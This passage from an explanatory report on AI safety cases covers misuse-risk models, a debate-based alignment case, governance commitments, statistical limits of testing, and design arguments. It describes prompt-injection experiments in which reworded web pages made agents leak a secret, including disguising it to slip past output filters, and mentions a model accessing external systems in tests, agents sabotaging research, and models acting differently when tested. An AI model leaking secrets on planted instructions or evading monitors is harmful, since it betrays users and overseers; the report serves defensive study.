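*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the damage from a successful attempt, *f*(*t*) describes how long people are willing to spend on an attempt, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after time *t*. The assistant's *uplift* is *R* with the safeguarded assistant available minus *R* with no assistant.

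The safeguards act on *p*(*t*). If a novice makes *Q* requests a day, *r* requests take *r*/*Q* days when the assistant answers freely. With safeguards, they take an extra *E*(*r*) days, the time spent getting round them. The model assumes that the novice makes the same requests in the same order, so that:

*p*(safeguarded) at *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days = *p*(unsafeguarded) at *r*/*Q* days

For example, a novice who makes 10 requests a day needs 30 days to make 300. If getting round the safeguards takes another 60 days, the novice needs 90 days to reach the chance of success that an assistant without safeguards would have given in 30, and some people will give up before then.

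Suppose there are 20 attempts a year, each lasting 60 days, and a success causes $50 million of damage. With no assistant, the chance of success is 0.1 per cent and the expected damage is $1 million a year. An unsafeguarded assistant raises these to 2 per cent and $20 million, and a safeguarded one to 0.3 per cent and $3 million. The safeguarded assistant's uplift is therefore $2 million a year, the increase over having no assistant. If there were actually 60 attempts a year, the uplift would be $6 million. The red team could not detect this mistake from its results, because it measures only how long it takes to get round the safeguards.

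The developer also has to keep the risk below the threshold after release, when many more people will be looking for jailbreaks. The red team keeps working, and the developer promises to fix the safeguards or restrict access within a month if the estimated risk is heading for the threshold. In a simulation with example values, someone discovers a jailbreak that works on every request, and the risk takes three months to cross the threshold, so a month is quick enough. A month would be much too slow for a harm that someone could cause in a few days, and the paper leaves that problem open.

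A real developer would need evidence for several kinds of claim:

- **The requests** have to represent what attackers would actually ask. The example case relies on expert judgement here.
- **The red team** has to be more skilled on average than novice attackers, with resources and motivation to match. The developer can show that it hired people with relevant credentials, paid them well for successful attacks and gave them no stake in the company.
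- **The test** has to resemble real use, both in the safeguards and in the model's behaviour.
- **The risk calculation** has to err on the side of caution. The evidence for its assumptions and for the values experts supply is again expert judgement.
- **The developer** has to keep the safeguards in place and respond in time. The evidence is its own stated policy.

The paper calls the calculation a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters", but says it is generally more helpful than no model. Relying on the model is reasonable when the result is far from the threshold, since the experts' estimates could be badly wrong without changing the decision. When the result is close to the threshold, the decision depends on their estimates of how many people will try to cause harm and how long they will persist.

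### An alignment case based on debate

Safeguards against misuse do not deal with a model that pursues harmful aims of its own. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) considers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. The paper assumes the agent is somewhat better than people at this work, so the company's staff cannot simply check its answers.

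The company would train the agent through a game between two AI systems. One breaks its answer to a question into smaller claims, and the other estimates the probability that each claim is true. When a claim is small enough for people to assess, a person or a simulation of human judgement decides whether it is true. The rewards should make honesty the best strategy for both players. The safety case needs four main claims, in which ε (epsilon) is the share of answers or actions that are wrong.

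| Claim | Evidence needed | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Training has brought both players close to their best strategies | A proof that realistic systems can play this well, signs that further training brings little gain, and evidence that neither player is avoiding moves that would earn more reward | No robust way to get the evidence about avoided moves |
| Players using those strategies are wrong in at most a small share of cases | A proof that the game gives nearly the same answers as examining every possible argument, and trial debates that test human judgement | No evidence yet that small errors in the probabilities leave the answers unchanged |
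| The share stays below ε in use | Evidence that the company has set up continued training correctly | Would not suffice where a few errors could do great harm |
| The setting can tolerate an error rate of ε | An analysis of how much harm that many errors could do | Depends on how well the company isolates the agent |

The tolerance claim is demanding because every error is assumed to have the worst possible result. If the agent takes 20,000 actions and ε is 1 in 1,000, up to 20 of them may be wrong. The company would have to show that even 20 actions chosen to do as much damage as possible could not cause an unacceptable outcome.

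The authors put the agent in a data centre with no outside connection. It works for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper, then the company resets the data centre. Let ρ (rho) be the largest loss that one decision can cause, and *k* the delay before retraining. The authors call a setting low-stakes when ρ × *k* is small compared with the total value at stake. With a perfect training objective, the total loss over *T* steps compared with an aligned system would grow no faster than ρ*k*√*T*, so the average loss per step would shrink as the agent kept working.

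Experiments only partly support the approach. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues report that debate helped judges reach accurate answers when the debaters had information the judges lacked, but that this benefit had not extended to debaters with little or no such advantage. They do not think their sketch can yet support a strong alignment argument. Even if the missing proofs were found, they would apply to debaters using their best strategies, and the company would still need evidence that training had produced such debaters.

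### The BIG argument

A safety case about a model's abilities leaves out most of what determines whether someone gets hurt. In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York (2025) point out that a model that could help a non-expert develop a biological weapon does no harm by itself. Someone must also want to use the knowledge and be able to obtain the materials. The researchers propose a safety case for the whole system that is "balanced, integrated and grounded".

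It has four linked parts. An *ethics argument* weighs safety against other values, such as fairness and human autonomy, and justifies the trade-offs to the people they affect. A *system safety argument* covers the product or procedure around the model, including its hazards, backups, monitoring and human oversight. The two parts below these cover the models themselves. The argument for a model trained for one purpose concentrates on its training and test data and its safety requirements. The argument for a general-purpose model concerns dangerous capabilities and guardrails. The cyber template and the misuse case would both belong in this last part.

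One of their examples is an AI system that recommends treatment for sepsis in intensive care. It might recommend a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for a patient whose blood pressure is already high. During training, developers can penalise the model for recommending this. An integrated case connects the clinical hazard to the penalty and to the evidence that the penalty worked, so a doctor and an engineer can check the same line of reasoning.

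The approach suits a hospital system because the people building the system know what it is for. The developer of a frontier model cannot write the system safety argument for thousands of products it has never seen. The companies building those products would have to write it, using whatever the developer tells them about the model. The BIG argument shows where evidence about a general-purpose model belongs in the case, but the developer still has to find that evidence. Habli and colleagues also acknowledge critics who see no robust evidence that safety cases are an effective way to regulate. They write that, in practice, industries adopt safety cases because the method looks sensible.

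### The York critique

In March 2026, Feakins, Habli and a third York researcher criticized the AI literature more directly. They object that it presents a system as safe "because the developer cannot find issues with the system upon deployment". In their view, a safety case should cover the system's whole life, including decisions about what to leave out of the training data, management's assessment of a risky design before anyone builds it, and monitoring until the system goes out of use.

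They add that AI researchers justify safety cases by citing how well these have worked in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. This justification fails if the researchers keep the name "safety case" but leave out the methods that produced those results.

Their objection is strongest where a choice during development would have removed or reduced a hazard. A test at release cannot show whether the developer made that choice, and by then it may be expensive to go back. But evidence from development is not enough on its own either. In the critique's example, training data contain information relevant to chemical and biological weapons, and there is too much data for the developer to remove all of that information. The developer therefore trains the model with human feedback to avoid harmful answers, then uses another training method to reduce the remaining risk. The development record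 gives a reason to expect good results, but the developer has to test the model to find out how well either method worked, and the tests show this only for the cases tried.

Feakins and colleagues also criticise the cyber template for supporting its claim about novel attacks with evidence but no argument. CAE notation lets an author attach evidence directly to a claim when the claim is specific enough, but this one is not. A monitoring plan shows that a developer is looking for new attacks. To conclude that such attacks pose no unacceptable risk, the developer would also have to argue that it will notice them and respond before they do serious harm. The gap that Feakins and colleagues identify is real, because Goemans and colleagues list a slow response as a possible defeater but do not answer it.

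Goemans and colleagues had already said that assurances about earlier decisions also matter, and that their template was only a proof of concept. Later work in the same tradition answers the critique better, although it was published before the critique. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues call a safety case "an ongoing process rather than a one-time certification", and their red team keeps attacking the safeguards after release. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues use theory about the training method as their central evidence, and describe their sketch as the first to do so. A safety case of that kind depends on a decision made during development.

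The criticism therefore fits the 2024 papers better than the 2025 ones, but it still applies to most of what a developer could submit now. The misuse case includes little about how the developer built the assistant, and the debate sketch depends on results that researchers do not yet have.

### What developers promise and governments require

Developers first promised safety cases for models more capable than their existing ones. In 2024, AISI noted that Anthropic's outlined rules for a future capability level included "affirmative cases", and that Google DeepMind's second level of deployment safeguards called for a "safety case with red team validation". By May 2025, according to Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, Google DeepMind had committed to safety cases for future systems that cross capability thresholds, while Anthropic and OpenAI had committed to similar documents. Under these commitments,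 the companies decided when a model had crossed a threshold.

OpenAI has since extended the idea to training. In August 2026 it said that an unreleased model had accessed external systems during internal cybersecurity tests, as eWeek reported in *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI tightened the restrictions on its research systems and paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour.

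About six weeks later, on 28 September, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. In these guidelines, OpenAI says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI treats that as an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that such cases are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

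Bu Shuqing's report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn (2026) describes the guidelines in more detail. The documentation should cover three things:

- **Training:** how the company finds and repairs flawed training tasks that would reward a model for cheating.
- **Containment:** how it isolates the model, and how it protects the research systems around it.
- **Monitoring:** how it detects known kinds of bad behaviour. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, the training run should pause automatically.

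Someone from another team writes a report looking for weaknesses in the safety case. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review it, and any one of them can stop the run. The company should also have a plan to immediately pause every affected run if a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case. At the time, OpenAI was still implementing these practices.

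The guidelines partly answer the York critique, because they require an argument while developers can still change the model. But Feakins and colleagues also object to separate cases for separate stages of development, because the stages affect one another. A case for a training run would have to connect with the later case for release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, sets out measures for research, internal use and public release in turn. To turn these measures into a through-life safety case, OpenAI would also have to argue that they are sufficient together.

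Governments mostly require developers to publish and follow risk-management procedures that the developers design themselves. The leading American example is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law trusts companies to choose suitable practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and gives government bodies powers to check what the companies say. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. The British safety-case regimes divide the work between company and state in a similar way, but a British offshore operator needs the regulator to accept its safety case, whereas SB 53 mainly gets companies to disclose evidence that the state can then examine.

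OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the framework that SB 53 requires and the public summary of OpenAI's safety and security framework under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It covers cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model, including any single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage.

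OpenAI defines tiers of capability for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, and tests which tier a model has reached. It has not defined tiers for harmful manipulation, and thinks that measures such as monitoring after release may deal with those risks better than tests beforehand. It treats the result of a one-off test as a lower bound on what the model can do, because better tools and techniques may reveal more. In some cases it has treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out. This puts the burden of proof on the claim that the model is *not* capable, as an inability argument would.

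The framework sets out procedures for many models, so it is not a safety case for any of them. One of its commitments comes much closer. When OpenAI approves a model, it documents its justification for accepting the risks and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. A developer could meet this commitment with a full safety case or with a few paragraphs of judgement about test results. Outsiders need both the justification and the expertise to assess it before they can tell which one the developer has produced. Singer and colleagues conclude that California still has to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models.

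## What testing can and cannot establish

Most of the evidence developers can now offer that a frontier model is safe comes from tests, and the best result a safety test can produce is a long run of trials without a failure. Such a run puts an upper bound on how often the system plausibly fails. The bound is easy to calculate, but it holds only under conditions that an attacker can break.

### The bound for a test with no failures

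Suppose a system fails in each trial with the same unknown probability *p*, and no trial affects another. A single trial passes with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* trials all pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The larger *p* is, the more surprising a clean run would be. To get a 95 per cent upper limit, testers find the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

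Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

A system that fails in more than 1.5 per cent of trials has less than a 5 per cent chance of passing 200 in a row, so 200 trials without a failure are evidence that the failure rate is no higher than that. They do not show that the system never fails. A system that fails once in 1,000 trials on average would pass the same test about 82 per cent of the time.

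Demonstrating a failure rate of no more than one in a million requires about 3 million trials with no failures, or about 4.7 million with one. Clopper and Pearson's 1934 method gives exact limits for any number of failures. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) uses it to check rules for when a language model should decline to answer a question. With no errors in 41 cases, the upper limit on the error rate is 7 per cent, and with none in 22 it is 13 per cent.

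The developer of the shopping assistant wanted to claim that replies leak the user's key in fewer than 3 tasks in 10 million. Supporting that claim by testing would take about 10 million clean test tasks. The 10,000 clean tasks in the earlier example only support a limit of 3 in 10,000, which is a thousand times higher than the developer's claim.

By the same arithmetic, a developer who wants to expect less than one leak over *N* customer tasks must show that *p* is below 1/*N*, which takes about 3*N* trials without a leak. The six-month claim covers 18 million tasks, so it requires about 54 million such trials.

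### Software that must almost never fail

Aircraft engineers faced this problem long before AI developers did. A common requirement for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this standard is not absurd, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have roughly a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

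In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test software to a very low failure rate. They treat each input as an independent trial with probability *p* of failure. If software receives *K* inputs an hour, the chance that it fails at least once in *t* hours is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷᵗ. A flight control system that takes ten inputs a second receives 360,000 during a ten-hour flight. To keep the chance of failure on that flight to one in a billion, it can fail on no more than about 3 inputs in 10¹⁵.

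A system that just meets this requirement runs for about 10 billion hours, on average, before it fails. Engineers testing one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 100 copies they would wait 11,415 years, and with 10,000 copies 114 years. Butler and Finelli say that testers of such expensive systems can rarely afford more than ten copies.

Finding and fixing bugs does not overcome the limits of testing, because the bugs that cause frequent failures show up early and those that remain are slow to appear. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to data from six programs and estimated that engineers would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to find the last bug they had to remove. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

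Engineers can also have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But separate teams often make the same mistakes. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails, another is more likely to fail too.

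Testing cannot easily establish that failures are independent. If two versions of a program fail together once in 10 million hours, engineers could run them for 100 years and probably never see it happen. A developer who multiplies the failure rates of several AI filters in a row is also assuming that they fail independently.

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a month in use, and testing one input takes a tenth of a second, a first failure expected after 1.14 million years of use would be expected after 16 days of testing. They set such systems aside because flight controls are nothing like them, but AI assistants are much closer. If a test task takes 30 seconds, a developer running 1,000 copies of the assistant can complete 3 million tasks in about 25 hours, so it is feasible to run enough trials for a bound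 of one in a million.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini revisit their earlier paper and agree that cheaper computing has made very long tests possible. Other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test equipment faithfully reproduces real conditions and whether the program that checks the results is correct. They say that the limit on what anyone can show depends on the system, the evidence available and how much testing someone will pay for, and that their earlier paper did not set a fixed numerical limit, as is commonly believed.

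### What earlier evidence can add

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. Littlewood and Strigini include that knowledge by using Bayesian statistics, which treats probability as a degree of belief and updates it as evidence arrives. Suppose an observer starts with almost no opinion and watches a system run for *t*₀ hours without failing. In their model, the probability that it will run for another *t* hours is:

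*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, an observer should give the system an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without one, but only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of running another million.

An observer who starts with more confidence will also end with more. Littlewood and Strigini represent the starting belief by two numbers, *a* and *b*, and the probability becomes:

[(*b* + *t*₀) / (*b* + *t*₀ + *t*)]ᵃ

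They ask what someone would have to believe beforehand to conclude, after only 1,000 clean hours, that the system has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure. A prior belief with parameters *a* = 0.11 and *b* = 837.2 leads to that conclusion. But an observer with that belief already gave the system a 45.8 per cent chance before the test began, so the 1,000 hours raised the figure by only about four percentage points.

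That belief needs its own evidence, which could come from a good record with the same development method. If all *n* earlier products met their targets, and the observer started with no opinion of the method, the chance that the next product will too is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes out of ten, the next product still has a one in twelve chance of missing its target. Even this assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing way to measure similarity between programs. They conclude that adding a good record to a clean test helps, but not dramatically.

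In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini described another way to use evidence from careful development and mathematical proof. Such evidence gives reasons to think that a program may contain no relevant faults, which is different from showing that it fails at some low rate, so an engineer could estimate the probability that the program is perfect. They complain, however, that nobody collects data on how often a property that engineers have "proved" turns out to be false.

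### How an attacker breaks the assumptions

The 3/*n* bound assumes that the trials are independent, that they come from the same distribution as real use, and that the system does not change. Researchers who use the bound for AI security sometimes state these assumptions. For example, *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) calculates an upper limit on the share of attacks that an AI filter misses, and assumes that the malicious test examples are independent samples from one fixed distribution.

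Repeating an attack does not provide independent evidence about other attacks. If testers write ten malicious pages and run each one 20 times, they have 200 trials of only ten attacks. The repetitions show how reliably the system resists those pages, but provide little evidence about whether it would resist a different one.

Random testing estimates a system's average chance of failure over the inputs that testers draw, but an attacker looks for the input most likely to make the system fail. Suppose one page in 10 million makes the shopping assistant leak the key every time. A developer who tests 3 million random pages will probably see no leak and can correctly claim an average rate below one in a million. An attacker who finds that page can use it on every customer who visits.

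The count of clean trials should start again whenever the developer updates the model, its instructions or its tools. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that only another long run without failures can show that it didn't. Attackers also change, because they learn from failed attempts and share what works. A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, so even realistic inputs can give a misleading result.

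### The Framing Gap experiment

An experiment from August 2026 shows how much the choice of wording matters. In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) gave an AI agent a made-up secret and asked it to summarise a web page. They instructed the agent not to reveal the secret to the user or send it anywhere except one trusted address. The attacker controlled only the text of the page. The agent's tools were dummies that recorded what it tried to send, so nothing real could leak.

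Each trial paired a run on a clean page with a run on a malicious page, and the agent made one decision in each run. Rahman and Kim counted an attack as successful only if the agent kept the secret in the clean run and leaked it in the malicious one. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and four small models that anyone can download.

Rahman and Kim began by running ten kinds of plainly worded attack on GPT-4o, 20 times each. The model leaked nothing in the 200 trials. They report an upper limit of 1.9 per cent on the leak rate, from a two-sided 95 per cent interval. The one-sided calculation above gives 1.5 per cent.

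They then rewrote one of the ten attacks in seven ways, keeping its goal the same. Some versions presented the leak as a routine technical step, and others made the attacker's address look trustworthy. GPT-4o leaked the secret in 64 of 160 trials (40 per cent) across the original page and the seven rewrites. Two of the rewrites worked every time, while the original and two other rewrites never did.

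| Model | Leaks with plainly worded attacks | Leaks with the reworded family |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 40.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 10.0% | 62.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 10.0% | 62.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.5% | 62.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22.0% | 86.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 26.0% | 27.5% |

The limit of 1.9 per cent was correct for further trials of the same ten attacks but did not cover other wordings. If each attack counts as one trial, the upper limit rises to 26 per cent, and even that holds only if the ten are a random sample of what attackers write. The figure of 40 per cent is no better as an estimate of real attacks, because it averages over eight pages that Rahman and Kim chose. When they repeated the test with the same settings, 51 of 160 trials (32 per cent) leaked.

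Telling the agent to keep the secret made little difference. In the repeated test, the reworded attacks succeeded 31.9 per cent of the time with the instruction and 38.1 per cent without it, and the plainly worded attacks failed in both cases. Rahman and Kim conclude that GPT-4o treated the planted text as part of its task and carried it out, so the attacks had no refusal to overcome.

To find out how much work an attacker would need to do, they wrote five new versions of one of the most successful pages and ran each ten times on GPT-4o. The success rates ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. They then calculated the chance that at least one version works when an attacker picks several at random:

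| Wordings tried | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|
| 1 | 52% |
| 2 | 82% |
| 3 | 96% |

Success rates of 100, 100, 60, 0 and 0 per cent would produce exactly these figures. There are ten ways to pick three pages out of five. Nine include a page that always works, and the tenth works 60 per cent of the time, so the average is 96 per cent. A tester who wrote only one of the two pages that never work would have recorded no leaks.

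This attacker already has a working method and only has to rephrase it. Inventing a new method was much harder. Rahman and Kim wrote 13 pages based on new ideas, and none caused a leak in 130 trials. Changing one detail in a page that already worked caused no leaks in 20 trials for one group of changes and 10 leaks in 40 trials for another. An attacker who obtains one working page can therefore get a lot of use out of it. But the 130 trials without a leak have the same weakness as the original 200, because someone else, or an automated search, might come up with better ideas.

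GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these rates do not carry over to current models, and Rahman and Kim say researchers should measure the gap again as models change. They also tried some of the pages on the ChatGPT product, which adds OpenAI's own protections to a model. ChatGPT leaked nothing in 48 trials, which puts the upper limit on its leak rate at 7.4 per cent. They could not tell whether a filter, different instructions or a different model prevented the leaks.

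### Which defences stopped the reworded attacks

Rahman and Kim tested several defences, some on GPT-4o and some on an agent built around Llama 3.1 8B. The two agents used different software, so their rates cannot be compared.

| Defence | Model | Leaks with reworded attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions that forbid sending the secret "in any form" | GPT-4o | 0 of 120 |
| The same instructions without that phrase | GPT-4o | 39 of 80 |
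| No defence | Llama 3.1 8B | 21.2% |
| Web page placed in a separate input channel | Llama 3.1 8B | 38.8% |
| SecAlign, a model trained to ignore planted instructions | Llama 3.1 8B | 32.5% |
| Separate planner and reader | Llama 3.1 8B | 0 of 80 |
| List of approved addresses | Any | 0 by design |

SecAlign worked against the kind of attack its developers designed it for. On a standard prompt injection, the ordinary Llama model followed the injected instruction in all 20 trials and SecAlign in none. But SecAlign failed to protect a secret held by an agent with tools, a task it was not trained for. Each Llama figure comes from a single run, and Rahman and Kim decline to say whether the two failed defences are better or worse than no defence.

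Rahman and Kim also built a filter that searches outgoing messages for the secret. It stopped every reworded attack that sent the secret as plain text. When the instructions on the malicious pages were to disguise the secret in simple ways, the filter reduced GPT-4o's leaks only from 56.7 to 50 per cent. After they improved the filter to undo those disguises, nothing leaked in 120 trials. They then tried three codes that the new filter could not undo. One got through every time, which made the overall leak rate 33.3 per cent.

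A separate model that checked the pages for malicious instructions did better. It flagged all 80 reworded pages it checked and none of the clean ones. But Rahman and Kim had told it what kind of attack to look for, so they treat this result as an upper bound on its performance.

The zeros in the table have different kinds of support. The agent leaked nothing in 120 trials when it was forbidden to send the secret "in any form", but that is the same kind of evidence as the original 200 clean trials, and removing one phrase brought the leaks back. A list of approved addresses blocks messages to any other address, however the attacker words the page. Splitting the agent so that the part reading the page never holds the secret also works regardless of wording. Rahman and Kim call the zero for this defence structural, although they mention one slip by the planner in 100 trials. The split agent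 produced a useful summary in nine out of ten clean runs.

### Statistical bounds on a model's outputs

Testers can avoid some of these problems by stating exactly which inputs a bound covers and sampling from them at random. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) calls such a bound a distributional guarantee. It is stronger than an empirical guarantee, which covers only the inputs testers tried, and weaker than a universal guarantee, which covers every action the AI could take.

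*How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to conversations in which someone gradually leads a model towards dangerous information. Its method, C³LLM, covers 28 scenarios about chemical and biological weapons and 40 about cybercrime. Each scenario has 100 related questions, with links between those that have similar meanings. A program draws 50 conversations at random, for example by following the links from one question to the next, and another model judges whether the answers are catastrophic. The Clopper–Pearson method then uses the number of conversations with catastrophic answers to calculate a 95 per cent confidence interval for the probability of such a conversation.

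With one way of drawing the cybercrime conversations, the median interval for the model DeepSeek-R1 ran from 72 to 94 per cent. For Amazon's Nova Premier it ran from 0 to 7.1 per cent, which is the two-sided interval for 50 conversations with no failures and the best result any model could get. Fifty conversations are enough to show that a model is dangerous, but a model that gave catastrophic answers in one conversation out of 100 would still have about a 61 per cent chance of giving none in 50. The intervals also apply only to conversations that the program can assemble from the prepared questions.

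*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for defining such distributions. The tester writes a short program that generates random prompts, and Lumos samples from it and calculates the interval. In one example, the program creates simulated road scenes and asks a model that can interpret images whether a right turn is possible. The correct answer is always yes. From 200 samples in clear weather, the 95 per cent interval for Qwen2-VL's share of correct answers was 78 to 88 per cent. In heavy rain, it was 3 to 10 per cent. Both intervals can be right because each applies only to its own weather, so anyone who relied on the clear-weather result in heavy rain would greatly overestimate the model's accuracy.

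C³LLM and Lumos estimate a model's behaviour from a sample of its answers. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) instead calculates limits on the probability of an acceptable response to one prompt, taking every possible response into account. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). BEAVER starts with the most probable beginnings of a response and extends them token by token. A checking program decides whether each completed response is acceptable, and BEAVER then adds up the probabilities.

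Suppose a search through a model's possible responses to a prompt has found acceptable responses with a total probability of 0.70 and unacceptable ones with a total of 0.15. The remaining 0.15 belongs to responses the search has not finished exploring, so the chance of an acceptable response must be between 0.70 and 0.85. This range involves no sampling error, and further searching can only narrow it. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) calculates only a lower limit on the chance of a harmful response. Wadhwa and colleagues observe that such a limit can show that a prompt is unsafe but never that it is safe.

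Wadhwa and colleagues tested five downloadable models and called a prompt risky if the chance of an unacceptable response was above 10 per cent. In a test for toxic language, the BEAVER method identified up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a method based on sampling. However, of 300 prompts that asked Qwen3-4B to complete code, BEAVER classed 103 as risky and 54 as safe, and could not classify the other 143.

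Testing randomly chosen prompts can also support a claim about the whole set they were drawn from. One privacy test combined ordinary requests with prepared instructions meant to make a model misbehave. It counted a prompt as risky if the model had more than a 10 per cent chance of giving out an email address from a leaked collection. With 95 per cent confidence, at least 42 per cent of the prompts were risky for each of the five models. The corresponding figure for insecure code was at least 27 per cent for every model.

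| Method | What the bound covers |
|---|---|
| C³LLM | Conversations drawn at random from 100 prepared questions per scenario |
| Lumos | Prompts that the tester's program can generate, with the probabilities it gives them |
| BEAVER, one prompt | Every response to that prompt, up to a maximum length |
| BEAVER, many prompts | A stated set of requests combined with prepared hostile instructions |

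All these bounds depend on the program or model that judges the responses. BEAVER also needs access to the model's token probabilities. Its tests limited responses to 16 or 32 tokens, which is usually much shorter than an agent's reply, because the computation grows quickly with length.

The developer of the shopping assistant could use Lumos to generate product pages, some containing prompt injections, and measure how often the assistant leaks the key. This would help the developer compare two versions of the assistant or find a serious weakness before release. But even if the assistant leaks nothing in a test of 3,000 pages, one page in 1,000 could still make it leak the key every time, and an attacker would need only one such page.

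## How a design argument rules out a class of failures

Testers can try only some of the pages an attacker might write. A design argument also covers pages nobody has written yet, because it shows that a failure requires a condition the system never provides, whatever input it receives.

### The form of the argument

A complete design argument has four steps:

1. Define the class of failures.
2. Identify a condition that every failure in the class needs.
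3. Show that the design removes that condition for every possible input.
4. List the assumptions on which the argument depends.

For the shopping assistant, the class might be every case in which the ordering tool sends the user's access key to an address other than the shop's. To do this, the tool has to open a connection to another address, so the developer writes it to open a connection only if the address matches the shop's. Engineers can read the code and prove that it contains no other way to open a connection. They assume, among other things, that the servers run the same code.

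Let *F* be the class of failures, *N* the condition and *A* all the assumptions together. The argument is then:

- Every run of the system that belongs to *F* meets condition *N*.
- If *A* holds, then for every input *x*, the system's run on *x* does not meet *N*.
- Therefore, if *A* holds, no input *x* produces a failure in *F*.

The conclusion follows by logic alone, so a critic who rejects it has to find a failure in the class that does not need *N*, an input for which the design leaves *N* in place, or a false assumption. A critic could also accept the argument but object that *F* is too narrow, for example because it leaves out keys that leak through the logs.

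A test that finds no failures shows only that none of the *n* inputs tried caused one. The statistical bound for other inputs may not hold when an attacker chooses them. The design argument covers every input, so the attacker's choice makes no difference.

The risk is still not zero, because the assumptions might be false. No failure in *F* can happen while *A* holds, so:

P(*F*) ≤ P(*A* is false)

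If there is a 1 per cent chance that a server runs an altered version of the tool, and the other assumptions are certain, the argument shows only that the chance of a leak through the tool is at most 1 per cent. The developer can lower that figure by checking the installed code.

In *The Architecture of Errors*, Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026) apply this distinction to published methods for removing errors from language models. Of the 28 results they collected, they count seven in which the error rate is zero by mathematical construction. In one of the others, a method reportedly eliminated every hallucination (invented fact) on a benchmark, but they treat this as an ordinary empirical result, which depends on the benchmark.

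### Constrained decoding, one token at a time

Most of those seven results come from constrained decoding, which makes a model write in an exact format. Programs that receive a model's output often need it in JSON, a standard notation for data with labelled fields, and a single missing quotation mark can make them reject it. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024), a version of GPT-4o trained to follow complicated formats scored 93 per cent on the company's benchmark, and adding constrained decoding raised the score to 100 per cent. Both scores are test results, but the decoder's design gives a reason to expect the second to hold on other inputs.

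The decoder is the software that picks each token using the probabilities the model supplies. A constrained decoder also has a grammar, a set of rules that defines which strings are valid. Before each pick, it works out which tokens could still lead to a valid string and sets the probability of all others to zero. It then scales up the remaining probabilities so they add up to 1.

Collura, Tit and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Within Your Bounds*, illustrate this with a tiny language, in which a valid string consists of balanced brackets followed by a single x. The strings x,x and (())x are valid, but (x is not. If the only tokens are the two brackets, x and a marker that ends the output, the decoder needs three rules:

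| Text so far | Tokens the decoder allows |
|---|---|
| No x yet, and every bracket closed | ( or x |
| At least one bracket still open | ( or ) |
| Ends in x | The end marker |

Suppose the model begins by giving ) a probability of 70 per cent, ( 20 per cent and x 10 per cent. The decoder removes ) because no valid string starts with a closing bracket. This leaves ( with a probability of two thirds and x with one third. If an attacker's text had raised the probability of ) to 99.9 per cent, the decoder would still have removed it.

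The proof that every finished output is valid takes three steps:

- **Start.** The empty text is the beginning of a valid string, such as x.
- **Each token.** If the text so far is the beginning of a valid string, the decoder allows only tokens that keep it so. The text therefore remains the beginning of a valid string throughout.
- **End.** The decoder allows the end marker only after x, when the text is itself a complete valid string.

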